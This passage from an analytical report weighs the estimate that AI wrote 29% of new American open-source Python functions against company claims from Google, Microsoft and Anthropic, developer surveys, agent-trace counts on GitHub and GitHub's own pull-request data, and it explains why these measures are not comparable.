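Daniotti et al. call the 29% "remarkably similar" to the shares claimed at Microsoft and Amazon, and say the agreement makes them more confident that their results hold beyond open-source Python. Their dollar estimates also depend on the results holding beyond that setting.

### The Amazon figure is probably Google's

For Microsoft, Daniotti et al. cite a Business Insider article of 30 April 2025, headlined "AI now writes a big chunk of code at Microsoft and Google". For Amazon, they cite a New York Times report from May 2025 about programmers who compare their jobs there to warehouse work.

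The second citation doesn't seem to support the claim. Jacobs's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* retells the New York Times report at length but gives no figure for the share of Amazon's code written by AI. Its only figure close to 29% is for Google, where more than 30% of code came from AI suggestions that developers accepted. Futurism's article on the same report mentions a 30% figure for Microsoft.

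The preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* compares the American share with those at Microsoft and Google, but its footnote for Google cites the New York Times report on Amazon. The mistake probably happened because the authors took Google's figure from that report and then, while revising the paper, changed "Google" to "Amazon" to match it.

Jacobs gives one percentage for Amazon, but it is an acceptance rate. Nearly 80% of "AI-generated code reviews", apparently meaning changes that AI proposed for review, shipped without further edits. If AI had proposed 100 of the company's 10,000 changes and 80 of those shipped unedited, the rate would be 80%, although AI had written only about 1% of the changes. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also said that AI had saved the equivalent of 4,500 years of developers' work, but that doesn't show how much of Amazon's code AI wrote either.

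So the comparison worth checking is with Microsoft and Google.

### Google: from a quarter to three-quarters

Pichai (2024), Google's chief executive, told investors on 29 October 2024 that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code" at Google, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. This is the best company figure to compare with the 29% because it dates from the last quarter covered by the GitHub data and also refers to new code.

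Pichai didn't say whether Google measured the share in characters, lines or whole changes. "Reviewed and accepted" excludes code that engineers rejected, but it's unclear whether the share includes code that they accepted and then rewrote.

Six months later Pichai gave a higher figure, and news reports disagreed about what it measured. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported that more than 30% of employees had accepted AI-suggested code. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) reported that developers wrote more than 30% of all code with AI's help and accepted AI suggestions in nearly a third of code changes.

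These are very different claims. If a third of Google's employees each accepted one AI suggestion a week, AI would have written almost none of the code. If a third of all changes contained a suggestion, and AI wrote 15% of the lines in those changes, it would have written 5% of all lines. CRN's version is the hardest to believe, because it presents the 30% as growth from October's 25%, which was a share of code.

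Google's figure then rose to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Engineers still had to approve the code, as EconoTimes notes, but they were working differently by then. In Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), Pichai calls the workflow "truly agentic", with engineers supervising agents that do the work. A measure designed for accepted suggestions would not suit this workflow, so Google may have changed its definition. A new definition is unlikely to explain all of the growth from 25% to 75%, but the figures may not be directly comparable.

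### Microsoft: "maybe 20, 30%"

Microsoft's figure comes from an on-stage conversation at a Meta event on 29 April 2025, where Mark Zuckerberg asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, how much of the company's code AI was writing. GeekWire (2025) quotes Nadella's answer as "maybe 20, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today", followed by "and some of our projects, are probably all written by software".

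Nadella probably meant new code. Taken literally, his statement covers all the code in Microsoft's repositories, old and new, which can hardly be right for a company with decades of software. If a quarter of that code dated from after the release of Copilot, AI would have had to write 80% of the newer code to reach 20% of the total, and it couldn't have reached 30% even by writing all of it.

It's also unclear whether he meant the whole company. The Manila Times published a transcript of the clip with "in some of our projects" instead of "and some of our projects". If that's correct, the 20% to 30% applies only to certain projects, and the company-wide share could be much lower. "Written by software" is also vague, since programmers have long used simpler tools to generate repetitive code, although the question was about AI.

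Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's CEO reveals that AI writes up to 30% of its code* rounds the share up to a third. It also reports Nadella's remark that Microsoft was getting better results from AI in Python than in C++, an older language common in operating systems and other software that has to run fast. The study covers only Python, so Microsoft's company-wide figure could be well below the share that should be compared with it. Suppose that AI wrote 25% of Microsoft's new code, that Python made up a fifth of that code, and that AI's share of the Python was twice its share of the rest. AI would then have written about 42% of the new Python, far above the study's 29%, even though the company-wide figure was close to it.

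### Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI

Zuckerberg said at the same event that he had no comparable number for Meta. He predicted that, for Llama, "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" within a year. Development includes planning and testing, so even if the forecast had come true, AI would not necessarily have written half of the code.

In 2026, Meta wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all engineers wrote equal amounts and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could meet this target by using AI for about 49% of its code. The share written by AI could be lower still, because AI may not write all the code it is used for.

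Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the highest figures. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months (Michigan Public, 2025). That September he said of Anthropic that "70, 80, 90 percent of the code is written by Claude" (quoted in Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*). At 70%, people would write three times as much of the code as at 90%. Google's figure that autumn was 50%, so the March forecast had not come true there.

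The OpenAI engineers who told Fortune in January 2026 that AI wrote all their code were describing only their own work, and some of their colleagues may still write code themselves.

### Four percentages from one week's code

The choice of measure matters a lot. Suppose a team merges 40 changes in one week, with 2,000 new lines in total.

- A chatbot wrote ten of the changes outright. Developers pasted in its 600 lines.
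- Another 14 changes are mixed. Developers typed 600 lines and accepted 200 more from the suggestions in their code editor.
- Developers typed the last 16 changes, also 600 lines, without AI.

| What the company counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions, out of all lines typed or accepted in the editor | 200 / 1,400 | 14% |
| Changes that AI wrote outright | 10 / 40 | 25% |
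| Merged lines that came from AI | 800 / 2,000 | 40% |
| Changes with any AI-written code | 24 / 40 | 60% |

All four figures are legitimate measures of how much AI contributed. The editor's count is lowest because it leaves out code that developers pasted from the chatbot. The last is highest because it counts any change with at least one accepted line.

The percentage also depends on whether a company counts AI-written lines that developers later rewrote. If the developers rewrote 200 of the AI's 800 lines before merging them, a company that counted only the remaining 600 would report 30% instead of 40%.

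The GitHub study counts whole functions, so its method would produce yet another number. If the functions were all about the same length, and the classifier flagged only those in the ten AI-written changes, the AI share would be 30%. That is close to the published 29%, but the team's employer could announce half or twice that share for the same week's code. Neither Pichai nor Nadella gave enough detail to place his figure in the table.

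### The companies' interest in the number

Pichai gave the October figure on an earnings call, shortly after describing Google's investments in AI. In the same remarks he announced that GitHub Copilot would offer Google's Gemini models. Microsoft sells Copilot and Anthropic sells Claude. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all benefit if other companies believe that AI can write a large share of their code.

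McKenna (2024), reporting on that call for Fortune, writes that some critics accused the big technology companies of promoting the benefits of their AI spending without showing any tangible effect on productivity or savings. The share of code written with AI suits this kind of promotion because it can rise without the company producing any more software.

A company can report a flattering number without lying. It can pick the 60% measure instead of the 14% one, or wait until its share is impressive before publishing it. If many companies wait, the published figures will be higher than the typical company's. Companies are less likely to make up a number on an earnings call, because American law punishes them for misleading investors about important facts.

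Employers can also raise the real share by pressing staff to use AI. Jacobs reports that AI tools are technically optional at Amazon, but that engineers told the New York Times they couldn't meet their output goals without them. Shopify's chief executive told staff that AI use was a "baseline expectation" and would count in performance reviews. Students and hobbyists on GitHub face no such pressure and usually have to pay for the tools themselves. These are reasons to expect a higher AI share inside such companies than in open-source projects.

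### What developers and managers report

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they reach people at many companies. EconoTimes reports two surveys, one by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, and one by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a third, by JetBrains, which makes code editors.

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
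|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 979 professionals who wrote code or managed developers | Code they contributed in 2025 that AI generated or significantly assisted | 42% on average |
| JetBrains, 2026 | Developers | New code that AI generated | 47% |
| New Relic, June 2026 | 200 American managers and executives at larger companies | Their organisation's weekly code that AI generated or significantly refactored | 67% of them chose the range from 51% to 75% |

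All three results are higher than 29%, as expected if AI use kept growing after 2024. The wording also matters, because "significantly assisted" can include help that the GitHub classifier doesn't detect.

Sonar surveyed only people who had used AI at work in the past year. If a fifth of all developers had not used it, and they wrote as much code as the others, the average for everyone would fall from 42% to about 34%. New Relic also surveyed only companies that already used AI in software engineering.

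The average of developers' AI shares can also differ from the AI share of all their code. Suppose one developer writes 900 functions, 20% of them with AI, and another writes 100, 80% of them with AI. Their average is 50%, but AI wrote 26% of their functions. This difference could matter because newcomers to GitHub had higher AI shares and may write less code.

The JetBrains figure is the hardest to interpret. Cross gives neither the wording of the question nor the number of people who answered it. The article describes the code as "AI-generated", but its summary describes it as "fully AI-generated", which would be a much stricter standard.

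Respondents may also misjudge how much of their code AI wrote, just as the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed. Managers have even less information, since they often don't see how a change was written. They gave higher answers than the developers in the JetBrains survey, but their companies were also larger and already committed to AI, so the gap doesn't prove that they exaggerated.

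Sonar's respondents expected AI to generate or assist with 55% of their code in 2026 and 65% in 2027. EconoTimes rightly keeps these forecasts separate from the estimates for 2025. It also warns against averaging Google's figure with the survey figures to get an industry-wide share, because each describes different people and different work.

### How much the match is worth

Daniotti et al. could have made a better case with Google's October figure. If Google's share rose steadily from 25% in late October 2024 to 30% in late April 2025, it was about 27% at the end of December, two points below the study's estimate for that time. Pichai said "more than" a quarter, so the gap may be smaller.

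The two numbers still describe different groups. Google and Microsoft employ engineers around the world, while the 29% covers only developers in the United States, which had the highest share of AI-written code among the six countries studied. Company code includes many languages besides Python. Professional teams are also more experienced than GitHub users as a whole, and experienced developers used AI less. These differences should lower the company figures compared with the study's, while paid tools and pressure from managers should raise them. The figures could be similar because AI use is similar or because these differences cancel out.

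There is still a good argument that the match is meaningful. The classifier uses the text of finished functions, while companies presumably rely on records from their coding tools or on what their engineers tell them. If the classifier mislabeled a new human habit as AI writing, that error would not affect Google's records. Both methods could be wrong, but to match, they would have to be wrong by similar amounts for different reasons.

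The groups are also connected. Companies build most commercial software partly from open-source code, and many developers use GitHub to find collaborators and show their skills to employers, as Daniotti et al. point out. Some people write both open-source and commercial code with the same AI models, so it would be surprising if AI wrote 29% of their public functions and 2% of their private ones.

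The agreement with Microsoft and Google is modest evidence for the 29% figure. Suppose that before seeing the study, someone thought any American share between 5% and 55% was equally likely, and would have accepted anything from 20% to 35% as a match. There would then be a 30% chance of a match by luck. The agreement counts against a true open-source share near 5% or 60%, but it can't narrow the range of 25% to 33% that plausible errors in the false positive rate leave open.

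The evidence can also become circular. Koren and colleagues cite Google's and Anthropic's figures as signs that AI coding spread fast, then cite the GitHub estimate as corroboration. Daniotti et al. use company figures to support the GitHub estimate. Both papers can reasonably compare the numbers, but the comparison is still one piece of evidence when it appears in both. It is also much easier to show that AI coding spread quickly than that open-source and company code had the same AI share.

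The biggest gap is between these companies and other employers. Microsoft and Google build AI models and had strong reasons to adopt them early. The estimate of $23 billion to $38 billion a year covers programming at all kinds of American employers, from banks and hospitals to small firms. If AI wrote 15% of the code at these employers instead of 29%, and the gain in output shrank in proportion, the estimate would fall to between $12 billion and $20 billion a year.

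A company could run the classifier on the Python functions its American engineers wrote in late 2024 and compare the result with its own figure for the same functions. It would need to publish only the two figures and an explanation of how it counted its own. If the two figures agreed at several companies, including some that don't sell AI, the case for applying the 29% beyond open source would be much stronger.

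## What do other ways of counting AI-written code on GitHub show?

Other researchers have counted AI-written code on GitHub by using different classifiers, looking for marks that coding agents leave, and searching for comments in which developers credit AI. GitHub also keeps its own records. Most of these counts show rapid growth since 2024, but none repeats the measurement behind the 29%.

### Another classifier, for whole files

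The closest alternative is *AI Code in the Wild*, in which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on commits made between 2022 and 2025 to the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub (users star projects they like or want to find again). They tested the detector on whole files in ten programming languages, whereas Daniotti et al. classified single functions in Python.

Wang and colleagues started with seven detectors made for prose. On code, some rarely flagged human code but missed a lot of AI code, while others missed little AI code but often flagged human code. The researchers combined them, using the first group for the clear cases and the second to help with the rest.

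They conclude that AI already wrote "a substantial fraction of new code" in these projects. It mostly wrote tests, documentation, routine restructuring and "glue code", which connects one part of a program to another. People still wrote most of the core logic and the settings that affect security. The GitHub study counts a routine test and a central algorithm equally. If AI and people divided the work the same way in the Python functions behind the 29%, AI's functions were on average less important than the ones people wrote.

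Wang and colleagues' test results call for caution because their human-written files date from 2008 to 2010. No LLM could have written files that old, but they are even older than the 2018 functions in the GitHub study. From 2008 to 2010, most Python programmers used Python 2, in which "print" needed no brackets, while today's LLMs write Python 3. A detector could therefore do well on this test partly by telling old code from new.

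The AI-written and human-written files also differ in subject. Wang and colleagues had 11 LLMs write code for 165 programming tasks, and 56% of the resulting files are for web and application development, compared with 26% of the human-written files. Daniotti et al. avoided this mismatch by having LLMs write functions that did the same jobs as the human-written ones.

The 1,000 most-starred projects are also a tiny and unusual part of GitHub, so the AI share elsewhere could be higher or lower.

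### Marks left by coding agents

Copilot's line-by-line suggestions and code pasted from ChatGPT leave no mark in a project's history, but agents often do. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used a list of the traces left by more than 50 agents. A project may contain a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which describes the code's organisation and conventions for agents. A commit message may end with a line naming the agent as co-author. Some agents open pull requests from their own GitHub accounts.

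On 21 February 2026, 12.08% of the 128,018 projects that Robbes and colleagues examined had files of this kind. A further 11.51%, seemingly of the projects without such files, had commits with an agent's mark. This reading gives exactly the total of 22.20% that they report. Their high estimate is 28.66%.

The high estimate is almost the same as the GitHub study's 29%, but only by coincidence, because it counts every project with at least one trace of an agent, however few of its commits the agent wrote. Robbes and colleagues found, though, that a sizeable proportion of the projects used agents heavily. Young projects were the most likely to use agents, but otherwise large, mature projects adopted them about as often as small ones.

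Counts based on traces can be too low, because Claude Code has a setting that turns off its marks in commits, and Codex, OpenAI's agent, lets users change the prefix that identifies its branches (separate lines of work within a project). They can also be too high, because a developer can add a CLAUDE.md file, try Claude Code once and never use it again.

The larger limitation for a comparison with the 29% is that coding agents emerged as a category only in the first half of 2025. A count of agent traces at the end of 2024 would have missed almost all AI-written code, because nearly all of it came from tools that leave no trace. If a developer pasted functions from ChatGPT in 2024 and switched to Claude Code in 2026, the count would miss her AI-written code in 2024 and detect it in 2026, even if AI wrote the same share of her code in both years. Counts of agent traces therefore exaggerate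 the growth of AI-written code to the extent that agents replaced older tools.

### The same marks as a share of commits or pull requests

AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) compares marked commits with all public commits on GitHub. In the week of 29 September 2025, Claude Code accounted for 180,000 of 27.7 million commits, or about 0.7%. In the week of 16 March 2026, it accounted for 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5%. All AI coding tools together accounted for roughly 5%.

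Total weekly commits more than doubled over those six months, and commits marked as Claude Code's account for only 8% of the increase. Some of the rest probably came from AI tools that left no mark or from developers who got more done with AI, but the counts can't show how much.

AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that the share of pull requests naming an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. It covers a million repositories of software that AI World considers critical open-source software.

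The figures in Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks the marks agents leave on public pull requests, are much less stable. The agent share in its sample was 32.5% through 27 September 2026 and 21% through 31 October. Developers are unlikely to have cut their agent use by a third in five weeks, so the drop probably comes mostly from the sample or from changes in how agents mark their work. A single figure from this index is therefore a poor guide to the actual agent share.

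The wording of a pull request may also suggest that AI was used, since chatbots tend to write long, neatly structured descriptions full of stock phrases. Researchers could look for such wording even when an agent has left no formal mark. But the wording is evidence about who wrote the description, not the code. A developer may write a change by hand and ask ChatGPT to describe it, or have an agent write the code and type "fixes login bug" herself. People also pick up phrases from chatbots, so a count based on wording needs an estimate of its false positive rate, as a code classifier does, and that rate may rise over time.

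### Comments that credit AI

Some developers leave comments saying that AI wrote their code, such as "generated by ChatGPT". *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) searched for such comments in Python and JavaScript code. Its 480 searches combined 16 names of AI tools with verbs such as "generated" and "suggested" and linking words such as "by". Filtering left 35,361 comments from December 2022 to March 2026, in almost 13,000 repositories.

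GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 files per query, so the researchers could not collect every match for the most common phrases. The searches also return comments that have nothing to do with AI, such as "written by Claude" where Claude is a person. Al Mujahid and colleagues discarded 173 false matches to get 500 valid comments for manual analysis.

Even without the limit on searches, counting comments would find only a small part of the code AI wrote. About 25,000 of the comments are in Python. If AI wrote just 5% of the 5 million functions in the GitHub study, that would be 250,000 functions, ten times the number of Python comments found across all of GitHub over a longer period of AI use. Most developers evidently don't label AI-written code, and those who do may differ from the rest.

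The comments better show what people used AI for. Of the 500 comments in the manual sample, 362 were about writing new code. The share about new code fell over time, while developers increasingly mentioned getting help with concepts and improving existing code. That kind of help can influence a function without making it look AI-written to a classifier.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used similar comments to study what AI-written code looks like. The researchers combined 11 tool names with six linking words to make 66 search phrases, which led to 44,616 files. They removed files in which the comment was about something else, such as a program that sends requests to ChatGPT. They used fixed rules for the easy cases and an LLM for most of the others, and judged the rest themselves. This left 19,816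 files from 12,749 commits.

A comment may apply to a whole file or to one function in it. Mao and colleagues wrote rules to work out which, mostly from the comment's position. For example, a comment just above a function usually describes that function, unless the comment contains a word such as "above" or "previous". They checked 100 of the functions selected this way and found that 87 were described in the comment as AI-written.

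Mao and colleagues then matched the AI-written code with code of similar length and in the same language, written for the same project before its first known use of AI. On more than 50 measures, the two sets of code differed much less than in earlier laboratory studies. They think this is because developers use AI carefully in real projects.

This is a mild reason for caution about the GitHub study. If AI-written code in real projects resembles the code around it, a classifier trained on functions that LLMs wrote from tidy descriptions may miss more of it than expected, and the 29% would be too low. But many of the measures concern structure, such as the number of branches in a function, while the classifier can also use names and comments. Running the classifier on Mao and colleagues' Python functions would test this directly. If 87% of the functions labelled AI-written really are, and the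 true and false positive rates match the worked example (95% and 10%), it should flag about 84% of them. If it flagged only 60%, it would be missing about a third of the AI-written functions.

### GitHub's own records

GitHub can see private repositories and can tell when someone starts an agent through its services, so its records cover far more than outsiders can count. Its 2026 *Octoverse* report says that more than 40% of pull requests in September began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. There were 110 million such pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). GitHub calls this share a minimum because it includes only agents that GitHub can detect.

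The share also includes changes that an agent drafted and a developer then largely rewrote. Among agent-started pull requests, 87% change more than one file, compared with 79% of pull requests in which GitHub detected no agent.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many pull requests had no detected agent. If 18 million was 17% of the total in March, there were about 90 million others. If 110 million was 40% of the total in September, there were about 165 million others. The agents' share more than doubled even though the number of other pull requests grew by as much as 80%. Some of that growth may come from agents that GitHub failed to detect.

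Most of the agents' pull requests are probably in private repositories. Amplifying counted about 2.1 million marked pull requests on public GitHub in a full week of October. That is around 9 million a month, less than a tenth of GitHub's figure of 110 million. Unmarked pull requests by agents may explain part of the difference, but there would have to be more than ten of them for every marked one to explain all of it. The 40% is therefore weak evidence about open-source projects, the only ones that Daniotti et al. studied.

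GitHub also reported that commits rose to 7.38 billion in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. Hüber's *GitHub*, a German news report on the company's annual conference, also reports a fivefold rise, while Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports a sixfold one. A ratio of about 5.5 would fit all three reports.

The rise is harder to trace through GitHub's earlier statements. The software developer Simon Willison quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying in April 2026 that there were "1 billion commits in 2025" (Willison, 2026), but the 2026 report gives 12.9 billion for the twelve months to September 2025. *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reports GitHub's statement in August that monthly commits had doubled from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9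 billion. If that figure and September's 7.38 billion counted the same thing, commits would have multiplied by about two and a half in about a month.

GitHub has probably changed what it counts. The 2026 report's totals generally include private repositories, and EconoTimes notes that GitHub recalculated its push counts for earlier years to match the new definitions. The fivefold or sixfold rise should be sound if GitHub counted both Septembers the same way, but a growth rate calculated by comparing a figure from the 2026 report with one from an earlier announcement would be unreliable.

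Definitions alone can't explain the rise, because the load on GitHub's computers also grew. The company added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year, according to Tom's Hardware, and the August peak in traffic contributed to an outage.

### Why these numbers don't form one curve

| Source | What was counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti et al. | New Python functions by American developers in open-source projects | End of 2024 | 29% |
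| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of an agent | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| AI Focus | Public commits marked by AI tools | March 2026 | about 5% |
| GitHub | Public and private pull requests started by an agent | March 2026 | 17% |
| AI World | Pull requests with an agent as co-author, in a million repositories | May 2026 | 10% |
| GitHub | Public and private pull requests started by an agent | September 2026 | over 40% |
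| Amplifying | Sampled public pull requests marked by an agent | October 2026 | 21% |

Comparing the Complexity Science Hub study's 29% with either AI Focus' 5% or GitHub's 40% gives an equally misleading picture of how AI use changed. The first comparison suggests that it collapsed between 2024 and March 2026, and the second that it grew moderately.

Converting one unit into another would require knowing how many functions a typical commit or pull request contains, and agents have changed that number. Suppose a developer needs a feature with five functions. In 2024 she might have pasted them from ChatGPT and saved them in one commit under her own name. An agent might produce the same five functions in a pull request with eight commits. Replit Agent, which builds programs from descriptions, saves a commit after each of the user's instructions, so a long conversation could produce 20 commits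 for the same feature. AI wrote all five functions in each case, but the number of commits marked as AI-written would be zero, eight or 20.

Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. But this total mixes units, because the report counts Codex in pull requests and Replit Agent in commits. The report warns that these units differ.

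Agents also increase the total from which a share is calculated. If a team opens 100 pull requests a month by hand and then adds an agent that opens another 67, the agent's share is 40%, even though people write as much as before. The extra pull requests might contain important features or small corrections that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make. Agents can increase the total number of functions too, but by less if they mostly make small edits, because the GitHub study counts only new or largely rewritten functions.

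Comparisons within one series are safer. AI Focus, AI World and GitHub each found that the agents' share grew several times over or more than doubled in about six months, so agents almost certainly spread quickly. AI also very likely writes a larger share of American Python functions than it did in 2024, since agents can write whole features and developers still have the older tools. But the figures in the table don't show how large the increase is, even when combined.

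### What it would take to extend the series past 2024

The series in *Science* ends in December 2024, and neither the paper nor its data archive estimates a national share for 2025 or 2026. Wang and colleagues' data run into 2025, but they used a different detector and studied different projects and languages, so their results can't be used to extend the series.

Extending the series would require new commits from developers in the same countries and a retrained classifier with newly measured error rates. Researchers should also run the new classifier on the 2024 data. If it gave 33% for the end of 2024 instead of 29%, four points of any later rise would come from the change of classifier.

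If AI's share of new code has become large, missing AI-written code would distort the estimate more than mistaking human code for AI-written code, which was the greater danger for the 2024 figure. Suppose that the classifier flags 78% of new functions. If it catches 95% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones, the AI share is 80%. If it wrongly flags 15% of human-written functions, the share is 79%. But if it instead catches only 85% of AI-written functions, the share is 91%. The rate at which the classifier misses AI-written code is also easier to measure, because researchers can generate as much AI-written code as they like.

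Agents would also make it harder to decide whose code to count. The study relies on the location in each developer's profile, but some agents commit under their own accounts, which aren't tied to a country. If an American developer asks such an agent for ten functions, a search of her commits would miss them, and the estimated AI share would be too low. Researchers would have to trace each agent's work back to the person who requested it, perhaps through the pull request or the task description.

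A few people running many agents could also dominate the result. If 99 developers write ten functions each without AI, and one developer's agents write 1,000, AI has written about half of the functions, although 99% of the developers didn't use it. A study would need to report both AI's share of all functions and the typical developer's share. A sample of 2,000 developers per country might be too small, because the estimate could change a lot depending on whether the sample included a few of these heavy users.
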